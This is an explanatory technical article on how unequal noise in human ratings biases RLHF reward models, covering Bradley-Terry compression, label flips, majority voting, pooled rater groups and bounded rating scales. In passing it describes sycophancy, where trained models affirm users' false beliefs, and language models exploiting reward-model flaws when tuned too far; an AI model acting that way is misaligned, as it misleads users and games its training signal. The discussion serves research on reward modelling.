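# Unequal noise in human feedback as a source of systematic reward model bias

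## How human ratings become a reward model, and what rater noise is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it when people can tell a better answer from a worse one but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Since people cannot judge every response the language model produces during training, developers first fit a reward model, a second neural network that learns from a limited set of human judgments to give each response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

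Rater noise is the variation in a person's judgments that would not recur if the same person judged the same item again. A rater who compares two poems may well choose differently next week, while a rater who runs two programs and sees one crash probably will not. Noise is unequal, or heteroskedastic, when its size differs by domain, topic, rater or group. The question is whether unequal noise makes reward models systematically score the noisier material too low or too high, and when that changes the trained language model.

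### Collecting the judgments

Raters mostly give their judgments as comparisons or as ratings. InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models from 2022, is the template for collecting comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The rankings used to train the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts.

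Many teams instead show raters two responses side by side and ask which is better and by how much. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a strong preference for either response at the ends and a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Developers then usually keep only which response the rater preferred, so a rater who was certain and one who barely leaned the same way contribute the same label. Lambert adds that many projects now replace human judgments with AI ones, and that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown.

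For ratings, people score each response on a fixed scale. For *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators in the United States score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three annotators scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The team kept the three annotators who agreed most closely and dropped samples on which those three still differed by more than two points. This filtering and the vendor's own checks removed about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between annotators can come from personal preference or misunderstanding of the task. They also removed prompts containing code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge it.

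### From judgments to scores

The standard way to fit a reward model to comparisons began as a way to estimate the playing strength of competitors from the results of their games. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. For two responses A and B to one prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers A as

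P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g = r(A) − r(B).

The quantity g is the reward gap between two responses. When the gap is 0, raters split evenly. They choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

To fit the reward model, the developer finds the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable under this formula. In practice, this means minimising the average loss, −log P, over all the choices in the data. If the network currently puts A ahead of B by 2, the loss for that comparison is 0.13 when the rater chose A and 2.13 when the rater chose B. If 88 out of 100 raters choose A, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is almost exactly 2. If 73 choose A, it is lowest at a gap of about 1. The learned gap is therefore the frequency of the raters' choices expressed as log odds.

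Real datasets seldom contain a hundred judgments of one pair. Often there is only one, so the network has to pool what it learns from similar pairs. It can do this because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number, as described in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

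The formula also contains an assumption about noise, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a true reward, the rater's impression of it deviates from that reward by a random amount, and the rater picks the response that makes the better impression. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two deviations has a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) and that distribution is the same for all prompts and responses. If the noise scale, which is the size of the random part, is s instead of 1, the exponent −g becomes −g/s. A single s for all the data changes only the units of the network's rewards. Unequal noise means that s varies across the data, which the standard formula does not allow for. Some papers use the inverse,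 1/s, and call it rationality or beta.

Fitting a model to ratings is simpler. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict five scores, one per attribute, by minimising the squared difference between each prediction and the annotators' score. If three annotators give a response 4, 3 and 2 for helpfulness, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is the mean, 3.

### From scores to a changed language model

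The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws N candidate responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. The penalty is needed because a language model that moves too far from its starting point tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the idealised solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ), where r is its reward. If τ = 1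 and two responses start out equally probable, a reward gap of 2 makes the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 1 makes it 2.7 times as probable. A gap of the wrong size therefore changes the trained model even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

### Three things called noise

Researchers in this literature use "noise" for random error, stable differences of taste, and errors that most raters share. Only random error is rater noise as defined above.

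An experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) isolates random error fairly well. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Differences between people cannot explain the other 24 cases, since each person's choices were compared only with their own earlier ones, though a few may reflect a real change of mind. Preferences first rated "slight" held up less often (59%) than those rated "much better" (74%). The Bradley-Terry formula would predict this from the smaller gaps between the responses alone, with no difference in the noise.

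Raters can disagree because their tastes differ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Each might give the same judgment again weeks later. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how many hold each view, but it does not remove the difference. Disagreement between raters about the same item mixes taste with random error. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure alone does not show how much of the remaining disagreement came from taste and how much from error.

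Some disagreement is hard to classify because raters interpret the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They treat this as a fault in the question, not a difference of values, and suggest improving the instrument. But a rater can apply a private reading of "helpful" with perfect consistency, so a repeat test would not detect it. Such differences in interpretation should therefore be grouped with the stable differences when measuring rater noise.

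The Bradley-Terry formula cannot separate differences in raters' tastes from random error. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each rater has a fixed opinion of every pair, and the randomness comes entirely from which rater the developer happens to ask. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula also follows if the randomness lies in the comparison itself.

In shared systematic error, most raters lean the same wrong way. The best-known case is sycophancy, where a language model tends to affirm what the user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues argue that if raters favour responses that agree with the user's mistake, the reward model learns to score agreement above correction. People do seem to like such answers. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality.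 Length is a less clear example. Longer responses are over-represented among those raters choose, according to work reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), but some longer responses really are better.

Adding raters does not correct an error they all share, and checking whether they agree does not reveal it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's judgment shifts with working conditions. If many raters work under the same conditions, their judgments may all shift in the same direction. Variation within each rater, which might seem like random error, would then look like agreement across the group.

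### Programs, poems and four kinds of wrong reward

Suppose a company trains one reward model on comparisons of coding answers and comparisons of poems, and that the better response is better by the same amount in both domains. The raters who judge code run it, and they pick the better answer 88% of the time. The raters who judge poems share one set of standards but apply them erratically, and they pick the better poem 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts those frequencies into a gap of 2 for the code and a gap of 1 for the poems. The true gaps are equal, so the learned gap for the poems is too small, an error known as compression. But someone who saw only the choices might reasonably conclude that people care less about the difference between the poems.

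Noise in real training data can be more uneven than this. The training mix in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) combines human comparisons on general tasks with pairs of programs that its suppliers made by planting bugs in working code. No rater has to decide which program is better, so those labels contain no rater noise. Creative writing pairs can't be labeled this way because, as *StoryAlign* (2026) notes, creative writing lacks standard solutions and is inherently subjective. But disagreement about a poem could come from differences in taste as easily as from random error, so it does not by itself show that the raters are erratic.

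To say that a reward model "under-rewards" or "over-rewards" poems could mean any of four things:

- Level: the average score of the domain is too low or too high. Poems as a whole score below coding answers that are equally good.
- Gap: the differences between responses within the domain are too small or too large. A fine poem gets too little credit over a poor one.
- Weight: some feature of the responses, or the taste of some group of raters, counts for too little or too much. Originality adds less to a poem's score than it adds to the poem.
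- Selection: the response that wins on score is worth less than its score, or more. The top poem out of a hundred scores 5 and deserves 3.

A reward model can get the average score for a domain right while getting the gap between responses wrong. Suppose two poems should score 3 and 1, but the reward model gives them 2.5 and 1.5. The average is still 2, so poems as a domain are scored correctly, but the gap has halved because the good poem's score is too low and the bad poem's is too high.

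Comparisons made only between responses to the same prompt do not determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by a constant so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero, but applying the same shift to every prompt does not make scores comparable across prompts. A fitted network still gives each prompt some level, which depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises, but within-prompt comparisons cannot show whether that level is right.

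A low average score for poems from such a reward model is therefore weak evidence that it under-rewards them. Ratings on a common scale would make score levels comparable across prompts, as would comparisons between responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons. A prompt's level cancels out in the idealised solution for reinforcement learning because it multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, although Wang and colleagues consider uneven levels a difficulty in practice. The level does affect which examples are kept when a developer uses one cut-off score to filter a dataset that contains both code and poems.

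## Theory: what unequal noise does to rewards learned from comparisons

In the example of the programs and the poems, the true gaps were equal, but the reward model learned a gap of 2 for the programs and 1 for the poems. This compression follows algebraically from including the noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula. Other forms of noise distort the rewards differently, and some change which response gets the highest reward.

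### Why noise shrinks the learned gap

The logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry formula arises if the errors in a rater's impressions of different responses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. With a noise scale of s and a true reward gap of g, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/s)).

A developer who fits the standard Bradley-Terry model sets s to 1. Since the learned gap ĝ is the log odds of the raters' choices, with unlimited data it is

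ĝ = g/s.

With s = 2, the poems' true gap of 2 therefore becomes a learned gap of 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) derives this choice probability for a noise scale that varies by prompt, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) has a version in which the scale depends on the rater. Doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every gap, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out in describing its simulated raters. If they labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time before the noise doubled, they label it correctly 75% of the time afterwards.

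The learned gap is exactly the true gap divided by s only when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, but more noise also shrinks the learned gap under other distributions. If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, a true gap of 2 produces a learned gap of 2.46 when s = 1 and 1.15 when s = 2, so doubling the noise shrinks the gap by a factor of 2.1.

When every comparison for a prompt has the same noise scale, the noise doesn't change how the learned rewards rank the responses. Relative to the prompt's average, good responses lose reward and bad ones gain it, so this kind of noise doesn't make a reward model under-reward poems in general.

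Compression is also relative, because the choices determine only the ratio g/s. A noise scale shared by all the data changes only the units of reward, so the harm comes from the ratio between the noise scales of two domains. Saying that the reward model compresses the gaps between poems is therefore equivalent to saying that it stretches the gaps between programs.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct the learned gap, because it approaches g/s even with unlimited data. Noise also increases the number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower bound on this number that rises with the square of the noise scale, so doubling the scale quadruples the bound.

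### Random flips and the ceiling on the gap

Some mistakes have nothing to do with how close the two responses are. A rater may click the wrong button or mix up the two columns on the screen. Suppose this reverses a fraction e of the labels at random. A label then names A either because the rater preferred A and the label survived, with probability (1 − e)P, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped, with probability e(1 − P). The sum is

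P(label names A) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

With e = 0.1, the reward model learns a true gap of 2 as 1.42 and a true gap of 4 as 2.05. At least a tenth of the labels are wrong however large the true gap is, so the learned gap cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The table compares flips with a larger noise scale and with a mixed pool of raters, half with a noise scale of 1 and half with a noise scale of 2.

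| True gap | Learned gap: noise scale 2 | Learned gap: half the raters at scale 1, half at 2 | Learned gap: scale 1, 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.61 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.68 | 2.19 |

A single noise scale shrinks every gap by the same proportion, while flips shrink the small gaps by about a fifth and the largest by almost three quarters. If raters of poems flipped labels in this way and raters of code did not, the reward model would keep most of a slightly better poem's advantage but barely distinguish a very large difference in quality from a large one. The mixed pool is in between. The gaps learned from it have no upper limit, but large gaps shrink more than small ones because the precise raters are almost unanimous about them and most of the dissent comes from the noisy raters.

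*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the flip result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It shows that the error in the fitted probability is 2e × |P − ½|. At e = 0.1, this is 7.6 percentage points for a true gap of 2 and 9.6 for a gap of 4. Those errors are similar, but near 100% a small change in probability is a large change in log odds, so the learned gap falls short by 0.58 in the first case and 1.95 in the second. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) identifies this shift in log odds as the reason the standard loss is biased when labels flip.

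Liang and colleagues cite studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but that figure includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones, so the rate of true flips is probably much lower. If all of the noise were random flipping, the ceiling would be 1.4 at 20% noise and 0.4 at 40%, and a reward model could hardly represent a strong preference.

The flip rate may also differ between comparisons, as in the model behind *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025). *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has an equivalent formula that gives each comparison its own reliability, 1 − e. Compression then varies from pair to pair, so the reward model can learn a smaller gap for the pair whose true gap is larger. If 30% of the labels flip, it learns a true gap of 4 as 0.81, which is less than a true gap of 1 between responses that raters judge without flips.

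### How the order can change

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their true average reward if the errors for all responses are independent and come from the same well-behaved distribution. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a separate score for each response.

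A neural network scores all responses from shared features instead of learning a separate score for each one. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features, and Liu and colleagues show that fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Suppose the true reward of a story is A + B, where A is its originality and B is the quality of its grammar. Raters judge originality with a noise scale of 2 and grammar with a noise scale of 1, and the two stories in each training comparison differ in only one of these features. The reward model then learns a weight of 0.5 for originality and 1 for grammar. A story with A = 3 and B = 0 has a higher true reward than one with A = 0 and B = 2, but the model scores the first 1.5 and the second 2.

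This is a stronger form of bias than compression within a domain, because the reward model scores the worse story higher. Xing suggests that the bias is likely to favor features that are easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence, because raters with limited time attend to these and can miss properties that take careful thought. If raters judge surface features more consistently, a reward model will tend to over-reward polish relative to substance. That prediction follows from the algebra, but reward models may also favor length and confidence for other reasons, including raters' shared liking for them.

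When domains share weights, noise in one also affects the rewards learned in the other. Suppose originality deserves a weight of 1 in both stories and advertising copy, but raters judge it with a noise scale of 2 in stories and 1 in copy. If the two domains supply equal numbers of comparisons and the responses always differ in originality by 1, a model with a single weight for both domains learns a weight of 0.74. It would learn 0.5 from the stories alone and 1 from the copy alone. Pooling therefore reduces the compression in stories and introduces some in copy. A larger network could learn a separate weight for each domain, which would confine the compression to stories.

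Learned rewards can rank responses in the wrong order even when every response has its own score, if the noise scale differs from pair to pair. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters have trouble seeing that A is better than B or C, but easily see that B is better than C. Suppose they choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if C's reward is set at 0, the best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the reward model ranks B first.

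*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. A response that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher reward. Here A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because B beats C so often, so B gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved that Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by this average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

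Noise tied to particular responses has a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options with average utilities from 0 to 1 and made the top fifth erratic, so that each had twice its average utility half the time and zero utility the other half. The learned scores closely followed the average win rate instead of the average utility. In this simulation, an erratic option with an average utility of 0.9 has the same win rate as a dependable one with a utility of 0.4. In general, erratic judgments pull a response's win rate towards 50%, which lowers the scores of good responses and raises those of bad ones.

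Noise can also reverse a majority if it weakens the effect of the reward gap but not a bias that raters share. Xing's model represents such a bias with a fixed term, which might stand for a habit of choosing the more familiar format. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the habit adds 0.6 to the log odds of choosing B. With a noise scale of 1, the log odds still favour A by 0.4, and raters choose A 60% of the time. With a noise scale of 2, the gap contributes only 0.5, the habit outweighs it, and raters choose A 48% of the time. Xing motivates the fixed term with a theory of how people ration attention but does not fully derive it from that theory. If noise weakened the habit as much as it weakened the effect of the gap, no reversal would occur.

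Real votes provide some evidence that a single score per item is not enough. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If one score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of models would sum to zero (for example, A over B, plus B over C, plus C over A). In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in log odds did not fit any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where chance was the only source of misfit (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). One would also expect an excess from pooling prompts and voters with different tastes, as Xing acknowledges, so the result does not show that unequal noise is the cause.

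### Raters who want different things

When groups of raters disagree, a noisier group loses influence over the reward. Suppose half the raters prefer response A by a utility gap of 1 and the other half prefer response B by the same gap, so A and B have equal average utility. The first group has a noise scale of 1 and chooses A 73% of the time, while the second has a noise scale of 2 and chooses B 62% of the time. The pooled labels favour A by 55% to 45%, so the reward model scores A 0.22 higher than B.

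The labels would return to a tie if the noisier group made up 65% of the raters, or if it preferred B twice as strongly, by a gap of 2. In the second case, average utility would favour B by 0.5, but the reward model would score the two responses as equal.

When the gap g is small, a rater with noise scale s chooses A with probability of roughly ½ + g/(4s), so pooled labels measure the average of g/s across raters. This average ranks responses by average utility if all raters have the same noise scale, but otherwise it weights each rater's preferences in proportion to 1/s. Noise scales can differ widely, at least in simple perceptual tasks. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, and found that sensitivity to the same true difference varied sixfold between participants.

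The calculation assumes that the two groups' utilities are on a common scale. If the second group's raters were instead precise but cared half as much, they would make the same choices, and their smaller influence would be appropriate.

Groups can also lose influence without any noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them well off. Most users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. If everyone votes consistently, each vote counts the same however much the voter cares, and the reward model scores the information too low. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that a pooled reward model under-represents minority preferences in a controlled, noise-free setting. So if a reward model under-represents a group's preferences,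 that alone doesn't show that the group's ratings were noisy.

Equal noise can make the pooled reward more faithful to average utility, because choice frequencies then reflect how much people care. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of rater value three responses differently. The first type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best. Shirali and colleagues found that raising everyone's noise scale from 1 to 2 moves the second response ahead of the first. The table gives the average win rates behind this change and extends the calculation to unequal noise.

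| Noise scale of first type | Noise scale of second type | Win rate of response 1 | Win rate of response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 52.0% | 53.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 57.5% | 48.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 48.2% | 56.2% |

When the types are equally noisy, the learned reward gives the right answer only at the larger noise scale. When their noise is unequal, it ranks the less noisy type's favourite response first, whether or not that response is best on average.

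Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a general limit for raters who share one noise scale. They compare the highest average utility that any choice of response could achieve with the average utility that a learning method achieves in the worst case. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person contributes one comparison, the ratio between them is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

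where β is the inverse of the noise scale. The bound applies to every method, even with unlimited comparisons. It is close to 1 when raters are very noisy, 1.08 when β = 1, and 2.53 when β = 5. Precise raters make the worst case worse because their votes say little about how strongly they feel. The theorem does not cover unequal noise, which would add the weighting by 1/s to this loss.

In general, pooled comparisons are not enough to identify the response with the highest average utility, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for raters without noise, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any preference model in which choice probabilities change continuously with reward, such as the Bradley-Terry model. Both proofs assume that the developer does not know which rater gave which label.

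### What majority voting changes

Developers often collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) shows how this lowers the rate of wrong labels. If each of three raters independently gives the wrong label 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the ceiling on the learned reward gap rises from 2.2 to about 3.5.

Voting also removes the record of how noisy the raters were. A comparison that split the raters two to one leaves the same label as one on which all three agreed. The reward model then learns the log odds of the majority's choice, which are larger than the log odds of a single rater's choice. For a true gap of 2, the standard formula gives these learned gaps:

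| Raters per comparison | Code (noise scale 1) | Poems (noise scale 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.20 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 1.95 |

When both domains have the same number of raters, voting widens both gaps, but the gap for code stays about twice as large as the gap for poems. With five raters for each pair of poems and one for each pair of programs, the learned gaps are 1.95 and 2.00, so the compression almost disappears. With one rater for each pair of poems and five for each pair of programs, the gap for code is more than four times as large. A developer who adds raters only where disagreement is high may therefore offset some compression unintentionally.

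*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the general case for a model that weights features, assuming all raters share the same true weights. Fitting the model to majority labels recovers the relative sizes of the weights but inflates them all by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of raters. Fitting it to all the separate labels gets both the relative sizes and the overall scale right, provided the noise formula is correct. If raters differ in their noise and the formula ignores this, adding raters to each item keeps improving the estimate of the relative weights from majority labels, while the improvement from using separate labels levels off.

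Their proof requires each rater's noise to depend only on the overall gap between two responses, not on which features differ, so it does not cover the stories, where raters judged originality less reliably than grammar. With three raters per comparison and feature differences of 1, majority voting raises the weight on originality from 0.5 to 0.75 and the weight on grammar from 1 to 1.53. The more original story still scores lower, now 2.3 against 3.1.

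Voting can also magnify the advantage of a less noisy group. In the example of two groups with opposite preferences, each label had a 55% chance of favouring A. If a developer draws 101 raters at random from the combined pool and keeps the majority's choice, A wins about 86% of the time. The learned reward gap rises from 0.22 to roughly 1.8, although the average utilities of A and B are still equal.

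## Theory: errors-in-variables and rewards learned from scores

When raters compare responses, the logistic formula turns noisier choices into a smaller reward gap. A developer who trains on numerical ratings doesn't use that formula, so unequal noise may have a different effect. The relevant theory is errors-in-variables, which describes how measurement error in a regression's variables affects its estimates. Its best-known result is that noise shrinks estimated effects. A simple analogy to that result fails for reward models trained on ratings, so it isn't grounds for expecting them to under-reward whatever raters judge noisily.

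### Why the textbook analogy fails

Suppose a researcher fits a straight line that predicts an outcome y from an input x, and the true slope is b. If the researcher records x with random error that is independent of its true value, the fitted slope approaches b × ρ, where

ρ = var(true x) / (var(true x) + var(error)).

This is the reliability ratio, the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the true value. If the true values and the errors both have variance 1, ρ is 0.5 and the fitted slope is half the true one, however much data the researcher collects. A reader's comment on the blog post *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) points out that if the errors in x become enormous, the recorded x carries no information and the line goes flat. In *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (2001), the economist Jerry Hausman recounts calling this shrinkage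 the "iron law of econometrics".

Random error in the outcome makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't bias it. If the errors in y average to zero at every value of x, the fitted slope still approaches b as the sample grows.

The rating is the outcome that the reward model learns to predict, and the input is the text of the prompt and the response, which the developer has exactly. If two poems deserve scores of 3 and 1, a network that minimises squared error learns the average rating of each, so with enough data it learns 3 and 1 whether the raters are precise or erratic.

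Unequal noise does not change this. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, prove that if outcome errors vary more in one arm of a clinical trial than in the other, the estimated treatment effect remains unbiased, although the usual formula for its standard error is wrong. They also simulated a trial of iron supplements in which measurement error raised the standard deviation of haemoglobin readings by 75%. The average estimated effect stayed at its true value of 6.9 grams per litre, but the share of simulated trials that failed to detect it rose from about 20% to 38%. Researchers can make up for the lost precision by dividing the planned sample size by the reliability ratio. By the same rule, a domain with a reliability ratio of 0.5 needs about twice as many ratings as one with no noise.

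Rewards fitted to ratings by squared error should therefore show no compression in large samples. This derivation assumes that rating errors average zero at every level of true quality. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) illustrates the condition with a diabetes model trained on diagnoses reported in a survey. If the gap between diagnosis and true disease correlates with a predictor, the model's errors can correlate with that predictor too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* similarly distinguishes random label noise, which neural networks often tolerate fairly well, from systematic shifts, which a reward model is likely to learn. But random noise in a rater's impression can become systematic error in the rating, because of either the scale or how the rater handles uncertainty.

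The iron law does apply when noisy ratings are the input, which can mislead someone who is checking a reward model. Suppose a reward model scores poems perfectly, and an analyst fits a line predicting its scores from human ratings with a reliability ratio of 0.5. The slope will be 0.5, and the analyst may conclude that the model understates the differences between poems. A line predicting the ratings from the scores would have a slope of 1. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) simulated how improvements in a language model affect its users and estimated each user's mix of tasks from their early activity. Errors in those estimates shrank the estimated effect of quality by 12% to 19%, and the shrinkage was larger with three weeks of activity than with seven. Dividing by the reliability ratio (disattenuation) brought the estimated effect close to the true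 value.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

On a scale from 1 to 5, a rater who overestimates an excellent response can't score it above 5. Suppose a rater's impression is one point too high 25% of the time, one point too low 25% of the time, and otherwise correct, and the rater gives the nearest available score. A response that deserves a 5 then gets a 4 25% of the time and a 5 otherwise, for an average of 4.75, while a response that deserves a 3 still averages 3. The table also gives the averages for two-point errors with the same probabilities.

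| Deserved rating | Average rating: errors of 1 point | Average rating: errors of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |

Errors of one point compress only the ends of the scale, while errors of two points shrink every gap between scores by a quarter. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this, because the errors bias the average.

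Unlike compression from comparisons within a prompt, this bias can change the average score of a whole domain. Suppose half the programs and half the poems deserve a 5 and the rest deserve a 4. If raters judge the programs without error and the poems with errors of two points, the programs average 4.5 and the poems about 4.1. A developer who keeps only responses that score at least 4.6 would keep the best programs and discard every poem, including those that deserve a 5. Noise lowers the average of a domain where most responses are good, raises it where most are bad, and does not change it where they are spread evenly around the middle of the scale.

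Even a small difference in how two groups use a scale can distort a comparison between them. In another simulation by Nab and colleagues, the instrument for the treated patients read 5% too high, while the one for the others was right on average. The estimated effect rose from 6.9 to 13.3, because haemoglobin levels were around 120 and 5% of that is about 6, nearly as large as the effect. Comparing average rewards across domains carries the same risk, since the difference in average quality may be small relative to the scores.

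The bias also depends on how ratings are combined. With errors of two points, three-quarters of raters give the best poems a 5, so the median of many ratings is 5 even though the mean is 4.5. With only three raters, the median is 4.69 on average. HelpSteer2 filtered ratings by agreement, which may have reduced this bias, though the effect would depend on how the errors are distributed.

Some models of noisy ratings include the limits of the rating scale. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) presents a method for learning rewards from ratings between 0 and n − 1. It treats a noisy rating as a random draw from these n ratings, with probabilities that depend on the true rating. If the true rating is n − 1, any error must therefore be downward.

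A comparison is the extreme case because its scale has only two points. If the correct label is 1, the only possible wrong label is 0. Hausman notes that binary outcomes are an exception to the rule that outcome error is harmless. In reward learning, for example, random flips limit how large the learned reward gap can be.

### Penalties that favour caution

Developers often regularise a network to keep it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. For example, they may add a penalty for large weights, which pulls estimates towards a default. Whether regularisation shrinks estimates more in noisier domains depends on how the developer sets the penalty.

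Take a response whose quality differs from its domain's average by d, and suppose n raters score it with a noise variance of v. If the developer minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of k × d², the estimate is on average

n / (n + k) × d.

The noise variance doesn't appear in this formula, so a fixed penalty shrinks the estimates for a noisy domain and a precise one by the same proportion if both domains have the same number of ratings.

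Noise affects how much the estimates shrink if the developer tunes the penalty separately for each domain. The most accurate estimates come from setting k to v divided by the variance of true quality, so the noisier domain gets a larger penalty. If true quality has a variance of 1 and each response has one rating, the best estimate keeps 80% of the observed difference when v is 0.25 and 50% when v is 1. Weighting can have the same effect without tuning. Statisticians often divide each squared error by its noise variance so that unreliable ratings count for less. With k fixed at 1 in both domains, this keeps 80% of the difference in the precise domain and 50% in the noisy one. A developer who gives noisy ratings less weight to improve accuracy may therefore start compressing differences more in the noisy domain than in the precise one.

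This form of compression does disappear as ratings accumulate. With ten ratings per response, the estimates keep 98% and 91% of the difference. Estimates in a noisy domain with many ratings can even shrink less than those in a precise domain with few. These figures are exact for a simple linear model. A neural network, however, pools information from similar responses, so it behaves as if it had more ratings of each one, and its training regularizes it in ways that no single penalty describes.

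### Raters who hedge

The ratings so far came from people who report their impressions directly. A rater who knows these impressions are unreliable may instead give a cautious answer. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) studies survey respondents who do this. In the working paper version, Hyslop and Imbens suggest that people aware of their own ignorance may treat a question about a value as a request for their best estimate.

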